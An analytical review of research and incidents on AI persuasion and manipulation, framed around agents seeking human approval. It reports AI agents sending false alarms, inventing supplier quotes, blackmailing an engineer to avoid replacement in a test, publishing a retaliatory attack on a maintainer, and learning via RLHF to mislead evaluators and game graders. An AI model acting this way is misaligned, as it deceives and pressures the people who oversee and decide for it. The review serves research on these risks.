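Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative cues in the policy conversations. They used a second language model to label the responses, after checking its labels against human ones. It labeled 30.3% of responses as containing at least one manipulative cue when the model was instructed to use such cues, and 8.8% when the model was given only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

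The researchers also ran conversations in which another language model played the participant. The rates were 64.5% with cue instructions, 22.3% with only a goal, and 1.9% when the task was to help the participant decide. Having a side to argue for seems to be enough to produce some manipulation, and an agent that needs approval to finish its task also has a side to argue for.

In the conversations with real people, the instructions more than tripled propensity but hardly changed efficacy. Of the people who had disagreed with the model on policy, about 49% switched to its side when it had cue instructions and 46% when it had only a goal. In each group, about 15% made a donation.

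Manipulative cues may still have had an effect, since some may have persuaded people while others put them off, leaving little overall change. The two groups' experiences also overlapped more than one would expect from the percentages, because each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues were scattered at random among responses, about 84% of five-exchange conversations would contain at least one at the higher rate, and 37% would at the lower rate. These figures are rough because cues probably cluster in particular conversations, but many people in the goal-only group must have seen at least one.

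The efficacy measure also includes the effect of honest arguments. If a model changes someone's mind with five good reasons and one appeal to guilt, the measure cannot show which mattered. This is why the researchers call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

For approval requests, the number of emotional pleas an agent makes would measure propensity, and the number of mistaken approvals those pleas cause would measure efficacy. Halving the number of pleas might not prevent any mistaken approvals, and an agent that seldom pleads could still cause many mistaken approvals by other means.

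### Fear, guilt and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether individual cues were associated with outcomes in the policy conversations, leaving out the rarest cues. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the person. No cue was significantly associated with signing the petition or donating.

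These correlations are not evidence that fear and guilt backfire, because the researchers did not assign the cues at random. The model chose when to use them, and it may have turned to fear when a person was already resisting. Suppose 100 participants are receptive and 60% of them change their minds, while another 100 are resistant and only 20% do. Appeals to fear have no effect on anyone, but the model uses them with 20 of the receptive people and 60 of the resistant ones. Then 30% of the people who received fear appeals would change their minds, compared with about 47% of the others.

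| Conversations | Receptive people | Resistant people | Changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an appeal to fear | 20 | 60 | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Without one | 80 | 40 | 56 of 120 (47%) |

Appeals to fear appear to reduce belief change by 17 percentage points even though they have no effect. The correlation between appeals and belief change could be negative even if each appeal made people slightly more likely to change their minds.

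The topic could mislead in a similar way. A model can easily frighten people when arguing against facial recognition, or cast doubt on the media when arguing against public broadcasters. If people's views on broadcasting are easier to change, doubt will appear more persuasive than fear even if it isn't. Conversation length could also mislead, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to use a cue and more time to persuade by other means.

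The positive correlations need the same caution, because othering and doubt may not be effective. To test causation, researchers could randomly assign people to a model that uses one specified cue or to an otherwise identical model that does not.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis found a modest positive effect of fear. It combined experiments that did compare messages in roughly this way, so it is better evidence about fear than these correlations, though its experiments were less similar to an AI conversation.

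### Steering people to a worse choice

Policy questions seldom have a right answer, so changing one's mind about them is not necessarily a mistake. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical choices with one sensible option and three harmful ones. Some participants chose a product, such as a fitness tracker. The harmful trackers were a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist, one over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Other participants decided how to respond to an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend.

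Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. A neutral agent tried to help them. A manipulative agent had the hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option, and a third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| Agent | Shifted to a harmful option, financial | Shifted to a harmful option, emotional |
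|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% | 13% |
| Hidden goal | 61% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 60% | 42% |

(The paper's abstract puts the neutral agent's financial figure at 36% instead of 28%, which would make the effect smaller but still large.)

The hidden goal at least nearly doubled the rate of harmful shifts, and adding the list of strategies did not increase it further. The strategies made people's ratings of the options shift more in the financial scenarios and less in the emotional ones.

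The experiment was a poor test of guilt and urgency, though, because the agent with the list seldom used them. Guilt trips made up 5% of its strategies in emotional scenarios and 2% in financial ones, and urgency made up 0.3% and 3%. It used "pleasure induction", or making people feel good, far more often (46% in emotional scenarios and 30% in financial ones). An agent seeking approval might likewise compliment the approver's judgement rather than plead for a patient. The comparison between the manipulative agents was also imperfect, because the one without a list could use any tactic it already knew.

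The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the agent with strategies mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the agent with only the goal. Even so, 79% found the agent with strategies helpful. An approver who notices that an agent is pressing for approval might still rely on it.

### Tone and donations

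In two experiments at Delft University of Technology, researchers varied an AI's emotional tone and then asked people for money. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people saw a happy image of a polar bear and her cubs, a distressing one, or no image. They then chatted for three minutes with an optimistic or pessimistic agent collecting for a fictional wildlife charity, and decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

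People trusted the optimistic agent more and thought it more competent, but they did not give it significantly more money (€5.42 on average, against €4.82).

The images seemed to backfire, since donations were highest with no image and lowest with the distressing one. Only the difference between those two was significant. People who saw no image also reported more empathy for the cause than those who saw the distressing one. The mock trials would suggest the opposite, since gruesome photographs often increased convictions. But the experiment used only one image of each kind, so the result may be specific to those pictures of polar bears. When participants divided another €10 between this charity and their favourite one, the images made no significant difference.

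The follow-up, *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing emotional wording. It used eight agents, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational arguments. The emotional agents told personal stories full of grief or joy, while the rational ones cited statistics and research. Among 360 participants, donations did not differ significantly between emotional and rational arguments.

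Rational agents seemed more competent, and people who thought an agent was more competent gave more. If approvers react similarly, a plea could make an agent somewhat less credible even if it arouses sympathy.

The pessimistic agents raised slightly more money than the optimistic ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance, although people trusted the pessimistic agents less. In the earlier experiment, the optimistic agents had raised slightly more. Small differences in opposite directions are to be expected if tone has little or no effect on giving.

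Both experiments were designed to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed small ones. The follow-up also didn't clearly separate emotional arguments from rational ones. In a separate check, people correctly identified the style of argument 74% of the time overall, but less than half the time when the agent was both pessimistic and rational, apparently because gloomy statistics sound emotional. An approval request that states a serious danger in plain words could be mistaken for an emotional appeal in the same way.

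### Facts as the main lever

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models persuaded 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion prompts. A basic prompt instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present plenty of facts and evidence.

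Facts worked best. Conversations moved people's agreement with a political statement by 10.6 percentage points with the information prompt, compared with 8.3 with the basic prompt. No other strategy beat the basic prompt by more than 1.4 points. Two did significantly worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which invites people to talk about their personal experience.

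The researchers then counted the factual claims in each conversation. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The information prompt's advantage is causal because the researchers assigned that prompt at random. They did not randomly assign the number of claims, so its association with persuasion may partly reflect something else, such as how expert the model sounded.

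When models stated more facts, they often stated more false ones. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with the information prompt. The false claims did not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no more people.

An agent seeking approval to restart the clinic's database might therefore be more persuasive if it left Mia out and wrote that restarts fixed 19 of the last 20 outages in under four minutes. An approver without access to the records could not tell if those figures were invented, and deleting the emotional words from the request would leave the figures in place.

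The experiment also compared conversations with single messages of about 200 words. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for the larger GPT-4.5. An approver usually reads and answers one message, so results from long conversations probably overstate how much a typical request influences the approver.

### Pleas to stay in a chat

The most openly emotional messages in this research come from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps responded with some form of emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, which shows that AI companions need not be prone to emotional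 pleading.

To measure how well manipulative messages keep people chatting, the researchers built an AI companion called Jessie and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. When participants said goodbye, Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages |
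|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the polite one, but the neediest plea had the smallest effect. The most effective reply promised one more thing to say, which worked by making people curious. Guilt did not explain the effect of any message. The researchers had expected this, because people rarely feel guilty towards someone they have just met. An approver who has worked with the same agent for months might react differently.

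Karpas (2026) suggests in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that people often recognise guilt and coercion and become wary. The results only partly fit that explanation, because the coercive message, in which Jessie pretended to grab the person's arm, came second.

People who stayed in the chat were also complying only weakly. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 15% they reacted negatively. Anger increased the number of messages people sent but not the time they spent chatting. A reply such as "Are you threatening me?" prolonged the chat slightly without giving the companion what it asked for. An approver could likewise argue with a pleading agent without approving its request.

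In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, and needy and coercive messages had the strongest effects. Companies that measured only how much more people chatted would miss these reactions.

### Which outcome is closest to an approval

None of these experiments asked anyone to let an agent act. They measured several other things, each of which resembles an approval in some ways:

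| Experiment | What people decided | Cost to them | Clearly wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, petition | Whether to sign | None | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues, money | Whether to donate, invest or spend a bonus | A small sum, as they believed | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | Which option to prefer | None (hypothetical) | Yes |
| Genç and colleagues, both experiments | How much of €10 to give | None (virtual money) | No |
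| Hackenburg and colleagues | How far they agreed with a statement | None | No |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Whether to keep chatting | Time | No |

Signing the petition is the measure most similar to approving an agent's request. Both are yes-or-no answers that take a moment and require no sacrifice from the person, and their consequences fall mostly on others. Signatures counted only if they supported the side the model had argued for. Measures of belief are less similar to approval, because people can act more readily while changing their minds less, as the Indian participants did.

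About 40.3% of participants signed after talking to the model given cue instructions, compared with 38.8% for the model given only a goal. The difference is 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 5). In the signal detection model, a shift of that size would raise mistaken approvals from 23% of unworthy requests to 24%, or to about 27% at the top of the interval. That is similar to the estimate for naming a victim and smaller than the one for alarming language.

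The estimate could be too low for approval requests. Most people have some opinion about facial recognition before a chatbot mentions it, but an approver may know nothing about a database restart except what the agent has written. The estimate also covers only the added effect of telling a model to use cues when it was already trying to persuade and already using some, so it is not the full difference between a loaded request and a plain one.

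The choices in Sabour and colleagues' experiment are a better model of a mistaken approval than the petition, because the petition had no wrong answer. The agent's hidden goal caused nearly all the harm in those choices, and the list of psychological tactics added almost none. An agent that plays down the 5% chance of losing the clinic's records could therefore mislead an approver more than one that mentions Mia.

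## Pleas, alarms and claimed emergencies in AI agents' messages

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers told a model to persuade people and measured how well it did. Agents carrying out tasks have also pleaded, raised alarms and made threats, apparently without being told to. Few real approval requests are public, so nearly all known examples come from other messages, such as emails to suppliers. These examples show that agents can write this way but give little idea of how often they do, because people tend to publish the most striking cases.

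An appeal made before a decision affects the approver much as the wording of an approval request does. Pressure after a refusal is a different problem, because the person has already considered the matter. It also matters whether the agent had grounds for its claim. An agent that misreads a delivery date may raise a false alarm that fits everything in its records, and an approver who asks for the evidence can find the mistake. But an agent that cites an offer it never received may also invent evidence for it.

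### False alarms in a simulated business

The best-documented alarms come from a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which nine language models each ran a vending machine business five times. Every agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and ordered its stock by email. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the suppliers' replies, so no person received any of the messages.

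Many runs went wrong because of the same small mistake. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods would be there that morning. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error because the delivery came later in the day. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this error as a disaster. Its emails became more alarming as the run went on:

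| Message number | Addressed to | Subject line | What had really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | The "Executive Team" | "URGENT: Critical Business Failure Imminent" | The agent had tried to stock goods before they arrived |
| 245 | "All Concerned Parties" | "FINAL NOTICE: Business Closure Due to System Failure" | No system had failed |
| 311 | All departments | "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination" | The usual $2 fee was due |
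| 359 | The FBI | "URGENT: ESCALATION TO FBI CYBER CRIMES DIVISION" | The usual $2 fee was due again |

The "final notice" gave the business less than 24 hours. This deadline was false because the agent had misread a rule. It believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, but the real condition was ten days in a row without paying the fee. Nobody could give in to these emails, because the simulation generated replies only from suppliers.

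Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, did write to someone who could answer, a supplier it believed had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods had come, but the agent had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. It emailed the supplier every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, more than 100 times the $272.50 it wanted refunded, and threatening "TOTAL LEGAL DESTRUCTION". The supplier evidently did not pay, because the agent was still making threats when the daily fee used up its money. A human supplier would soon have stopped believing the deadlines, since each passed without consequence.

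Agents also responded to trouble in ways other than alarm. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery, then wrote its commands as ordinary text and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash decided that its business had failed and at one point wrote, "I'm begging you. Please, give me something to do." It was replying to an automatic reminder that repeated the same sentence whenever an agent stopped using its tools. The plea could not have gained the agent anything, so emotional wording is not always an attempt to persuade. About 100 messages later, the agent found that its goods had arrived and went back to selling.

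The same model also wrote plain messages. In its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 60 cans of Red Bull from a supplier in an email that listed its remaining stock and average daily sales. The alarming emails came from a run in which the agent believed it was failing. A test in which every task goes smoothly might therefore miss alarming wording.

### Invented offers from later models

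These models date from early 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and adds delays and suppliers who work against the agent. In this version, an agent that complains about a missing order may be right.

Reports on the newer models have dealt more with deception than with alarm. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, had found that several Claude models deceived others in pursuit of profit. According to its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed none of this deception but still joined some price cartels. Less than two weeks later, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models.

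TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in August, Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers in the competitive version of a vending test. Each agent's task was to make more money than the others, and Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182.

A made-up quote makes the supplier think it will lose the order unless it cuts its price. Like a false deadline, it makes the consequences of refusing look worse than they are. It needs no emotional words, so a neutral rewrite, which keeps the facts of a request and removes the emotional language, would leave it in place. It is unclear how many of the simulated suppliers lowered their prices, so the record balance is weak evidence that the tactic worked.

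The agents could also email a manager, but every message got the same automatic reply, so the test could not show whether an appeal to a decision-maker would succeed.

The task changed along with the models, and neither the old results nor the new ones include a count of alarming messages, so the results don't show whether newer models have replaced alarm with calm deception.

### Pleas from a model facing replacement

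An agent can also plead on its own behalf. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, describes the results of a test that Anthropic set in a fictional company. The model learned from emails that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

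According to the card, Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers". To provoke more extreme behaviour, the testers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail or accept its replacement. It then threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

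The 84% figure, often quoted on its own, measures how often the model turned to blackmail once the testers had ruled out pleading, so it doesn't show how often the model pleads or how it would word a plea to someone whose permission it needed.

In the test's fiction, the threat of replacement was real and the decision-makers could stop it, so a plea that gave the model's reasons would have been accurate and relevant. The same plea would be harder to defend in an approval request. An agent that wrote "if you refuse, my operator will replace me" might be telling the truth, but its own future is irrelevant to whether the clinic should skip a backup.

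Every person in the scenario was fictional, so nobody could give way. Anthropic found this behaviour difficult to provoke and saw no sign that it affected the model's ordinary work. The company also acknowledges that in any test like this, a model may recognise the fiction and act differently than it would in a real situation.

### Alarms sent to real people

Andon Labs has also let agents deal with the public. One of them, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm that the company calls a "controlled experiment", according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. When Mona gets an order wrong, it often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY", asking them to cancel or change the order, according to the company's own description, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

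Mona's odder purchases have included 6,000 napkins and 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Such cases may be somewhat urgent, because a supplier cannot easily cancel an order that has left the warehouse. But the word "emergency" exaggerates the problem and hides that the agent caused it. This fault differs from Haiku's sincere mistake and Opus 5's invented quotes because an order really did need changing, so the claim was partly true.

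It is also unclear how often the suppliers agreed. Willison objects that they never chose to take part in the experiment, and argues that people should check an agent's outgoing messages whenever those messages affect outsiders. Mona would then need approval from someone at Andon Labs before sending an "EMERGENCY" email, and might put the same heading on its request for approval.

In an earlier experiment, an agent raised an alarm about itself. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. On 31 March the agent, nicknamed Claudius, referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

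The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, although its email tool could not send real ones. The episode ended after it noticed that the date was 1 April. It said that the confusion had been explained as an April Fool's joke at a meeting with security, but no such meeting took place.

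Claudius reacted both times after a person corrected it. The threat was based on a false belief and achieved nothing. The alarm was partly justified because something had gone badly wrong, though the fault was in the agent itself. Anthropic does not know what set off the confusion. An unusually alarming request may be a good reason for an approver to stop the agent and find out what has happened to it, whether or not the requested action is sound.

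The most emotional messages have the weakest source, a pseudonymous X account called "Grok's Therapist", whose owner posted screenshots. The Tribune's *‘60 messages in 6 hours’* retells the story. The owner had been ill for several days and went to bed at about 11 pm without telling two AI agents that were running on a laptop. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software for setting up personal agents on one's own computer. Over the next six hours, they sent more than 60 messages.

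The agents asked only for a sign that the owner was safe. "One word is enough," one message read. The last message included "I'M SCARED. I LOVE YOU." The agents also searched the laptop for the owner's home address and emergency contacts, and looked for a way to call the emergency services, but had no access to a telephone.

There was no emergency, though the alarm was an understandable mistake if the agents had a record of the owner's illness. The owner slept through the messages and so didn't give in that night, but has since let the agents make calls. If the story is true, it is the clearest case of emotional messages leading an owner to give agents more permissions, and another false alarm could send police to the home of someone who is only asleep. Nobody else has confirmed the story, and the owner could have encouraged the agents to write like this beforehand or chosen the most dramatic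 screenshots.

### An attack on a maintainer who said no

A much better-documented case began with something close to an approval request. Programmers who want to change a shared project ask its maintainers to accept the new code by sending a "pull request". In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, which also ran on OpenClaw, sent one to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month.

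In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, describes closing the request because the project requires that a human who understands the change take part. The maintainers had also set this task aside for new programmers to learn on.

In response, the agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published a blog post of about 1,100 words against him. According to Willison, it also replied to the closed request with a link to the post. In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting a "little fiefdom", and told him he was "better than this". Some details in the post were false. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

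The main cues were shame and blame. Under the scheme Akbulut and colleagues used for manipulative cues, much of the post would count as "othering and maligning" and some as an appeal to guilt. The agent claimed no emergency and set no deadline. The attack came after Shambaugh had refused, so it could not have influenced his first answer, but it could have pushed him to reverse it or made him and other maintainers more hesitant to refuse the next agent.

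Shambaugh did not give in. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the type of machine to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code whoever had written it. Shambaugh calls the attack "ineffectual" but believes a similar one would already work on the right person. He was unusually well prepared, because he had used coding agents himself and recognised at once that an agent had written the post. Someone who thought an obsessive stranger had written it might have reacted very differently.

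The post had more effect on bystanders. In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These comments were generally more common where someone had linked directly to the agent's post than where people had read his account or the original discussion. An approver who sees only what the agent has written is in a similar position to those commenters. The estimate is rough and comes from the target of the attack. People who shared the agent's post may also have had readers who already agreed with it.

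The operator's role in this is harder to establish. Shambaugh found from the agent's public activity that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that nobody was steering it step by step, but the operator could have told it beforehand to retaliate against anyone who refused its code.

The agent's own statements are little help. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it only after the incident to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. The same comment gave a confused account of who had deployed it. The operator later came forward. Anyone checking an operator's account of such an incident would need the full history of the agent's instructions, because OpenClaw agents can rewrite the file that sets their personality.

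The agent apologised to Shambaugh and kept sending code to other projects. The apology makes little practical difference to a maintainer deciding whether to refuse an agent's work, because the attack was public long enough to win supporters.

Models also put pressure on other models that refuse them. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark (2026), a model has to get a simple piece of office work from another model, which politely declines. Some models escalated to threatening the other model's existence. TechRepublic notes that an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst of this behaviour across the models tested. The benchmark tested only messages between AI systems, and a model might treat a human approver quite differently.

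### Requests to an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the shop experiment, run with newer models, that did involve approval requests. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before it bought anything. The paper quotes none of those requests, but it gives figures for Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, which went to Seymour Cash, a second agent that acted as the shop's chief executive.

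Seymour approved nearly 90% of these requests, refusing more than 100 and approving about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour's arrival, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these meant giving up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money despite having Seymour as its chief executive.

There is no evidence that pleading won these approvals. Seymour and Claudius used the same underlying model, and Anthropic suspects that many of the experiment's problems came from training its models to be helpful. A generous reviewer could have approved even plainly worded requests. When companies use one model to check another's actions, the reviewer may share the agent's weaknesses.

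The experiment left a record of more than 900 requests and the decision on each, so Anthropic could compare the wording of those Seymour approved with the wording of those it refused. But if Claudius pleaded hardest when its case was weakest, the comparison could make emotional wording look less effective than it was.

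## Evidence from training and model internals on why agents write this way

Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the FBI about a $2 fee without being told to, so something in its training must have made that kind of message likely. It may have imitated people, who plead and warn when they are in trouble. Training may have rewarded whatever wins approval. Or a pattern inside the model with effects similar to those of desperation may have shaped what it wrote.

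These explanations are compatible. A model could learn to plead from novels, keep doing it because it earns approval, and do it when a particular internal pattern is active. But the explanations suggest different remedies, and the evidence for all of them is indirect. Researchers have studied wrong answers, blackmail and expressions of distress, but none of the experiments below trained a model to write urgent approval requests.

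### Imitation of human text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of mostly human writing. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that developers cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and suggests that the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. An agent whose shop seems to be failing might therefore write as a desperate shopkeeper would.

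Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide controlled evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining text affects later behaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment varied documents about AI, not documents about people pleading, so it supports the general idea that models imitate their pretraining text but provides little evidence about urgent wording.

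Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for the blackmail in its tests of Claude Opus 4. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers, who say the model "most likely learned" such behaviour from science fiction. This is an informed opinion about the cause, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

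Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, came closer to separating what models learn in pretraining from what post-training adds. They gave nine models puzzles and questions, kept rejecting the answers, and had another language model score each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, the largest Gemma model they tested scored 5 or more over 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

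The researchers then had pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written replies. The pretrained versions expressed broadly similar amounts of frustration. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the partly written reply was neutral, the post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for the pretrained Gemma and 0% for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

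So imitation may explain why all these models can sound distressed, and post-training may explain why only some of them often do. Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details of Gemma's post-training, so they could not tell which part of it was responsible. The cause may not have been human approval. Google also made Gemini 2.0 Flash, which begged for something to do in the vending simulation, but nobody outside the company can check whether the cause is the same.

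A model that writes "I give up" is also not asking for permission. Still, the tendency to write frustrated replies was easy to remove. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, with one frustrated and one calm reply to the same question in each pair. This cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% without lowering the model's scores on math and reasoning tests. Reassuring the model in the prompt worked less well, and 10.5% of its replies to number puzzles were still highly frustrated.

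### Reward for winning approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common form of post-training. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second one scores highly. If people rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one, training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the classic test of this worry. It compared models before and after RLHF at answering questions about long passages and writing short programs. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then. For each task, people judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which version had written them. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged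 the programs had ten minutes per program.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose simple tests because people who checked programs mostly wrote simple ones.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Rise in overall approval (points) |
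|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy did improve, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward seems to be the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

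In the signal detection model, these increases in accepted wrong answers correspond to a threshold shift of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. That is about the shift assumed in the original illustration, and larger than the estimates for naming a victim or using alarming language. But the models achieved it by inventing more believable evidence, arguing more consistently for wrong answers, and writing tangled programs that passed the checks people were likely to run, rather than by pleading.

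Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded a model directly for getting a thumbs up from users simulated by another language model. The main model, Llama 3 8B, had already been through ordinary safety training. It worked in four settings: therapy-style chats, travel booking, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

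The booking assistant most resembles an agent seeking approval. Its booking tool always failed, and users tended to give a thumbs down when it admitted this. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In the advice setting, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful action, much as an agent might leave out the risk to the clinic's records.

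Williams and colleagues also varied how many of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. If approvers differ in this way, an agent trained on their answers could learn to plead only with those who give in, and its average rate of pleading would then look harmless.

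In the booking setting, using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead. Similarly, if a filter removed only openly emotional requests, an agent might still learn subtler ways to get approval.

Reward favours pleading only if pleas persuade whoever gives the approval during training. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds that an agent pleads by *e*^*d*, where *d* is the approval rate for pleading requests minus the rate for plain ones. If an agent starts by pleading in 1% of requests, and pleading raises its approval rate by five percentage points, it will plead in 60% of requests after 100 rounds. If pleading lowers the rate by five points instead, the agent will almost never plead by then.

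Akbulut and colleagues measured a difference of 1.6 points in petition signatures. If pleading gains the agent that much, it will plead in only 5% of requests after 100 rounds but in 55% after 300. Training could therefore make pleading a habit even if its advantage is too small for most experiments to detect. However, the number of rounds is arbitrary, and real training is noisy enough to lose such a small advantage.

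An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks might come under the same pressure, because an approver can stop it from finishing them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the related risk that a model learns to prioritise its grader's judgement over what its developers want. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work in training.

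They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

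| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. On average across 14 tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters of coding style. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and company leaders. Højmark and colleagues note related signs in newer models. In Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic found that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training.

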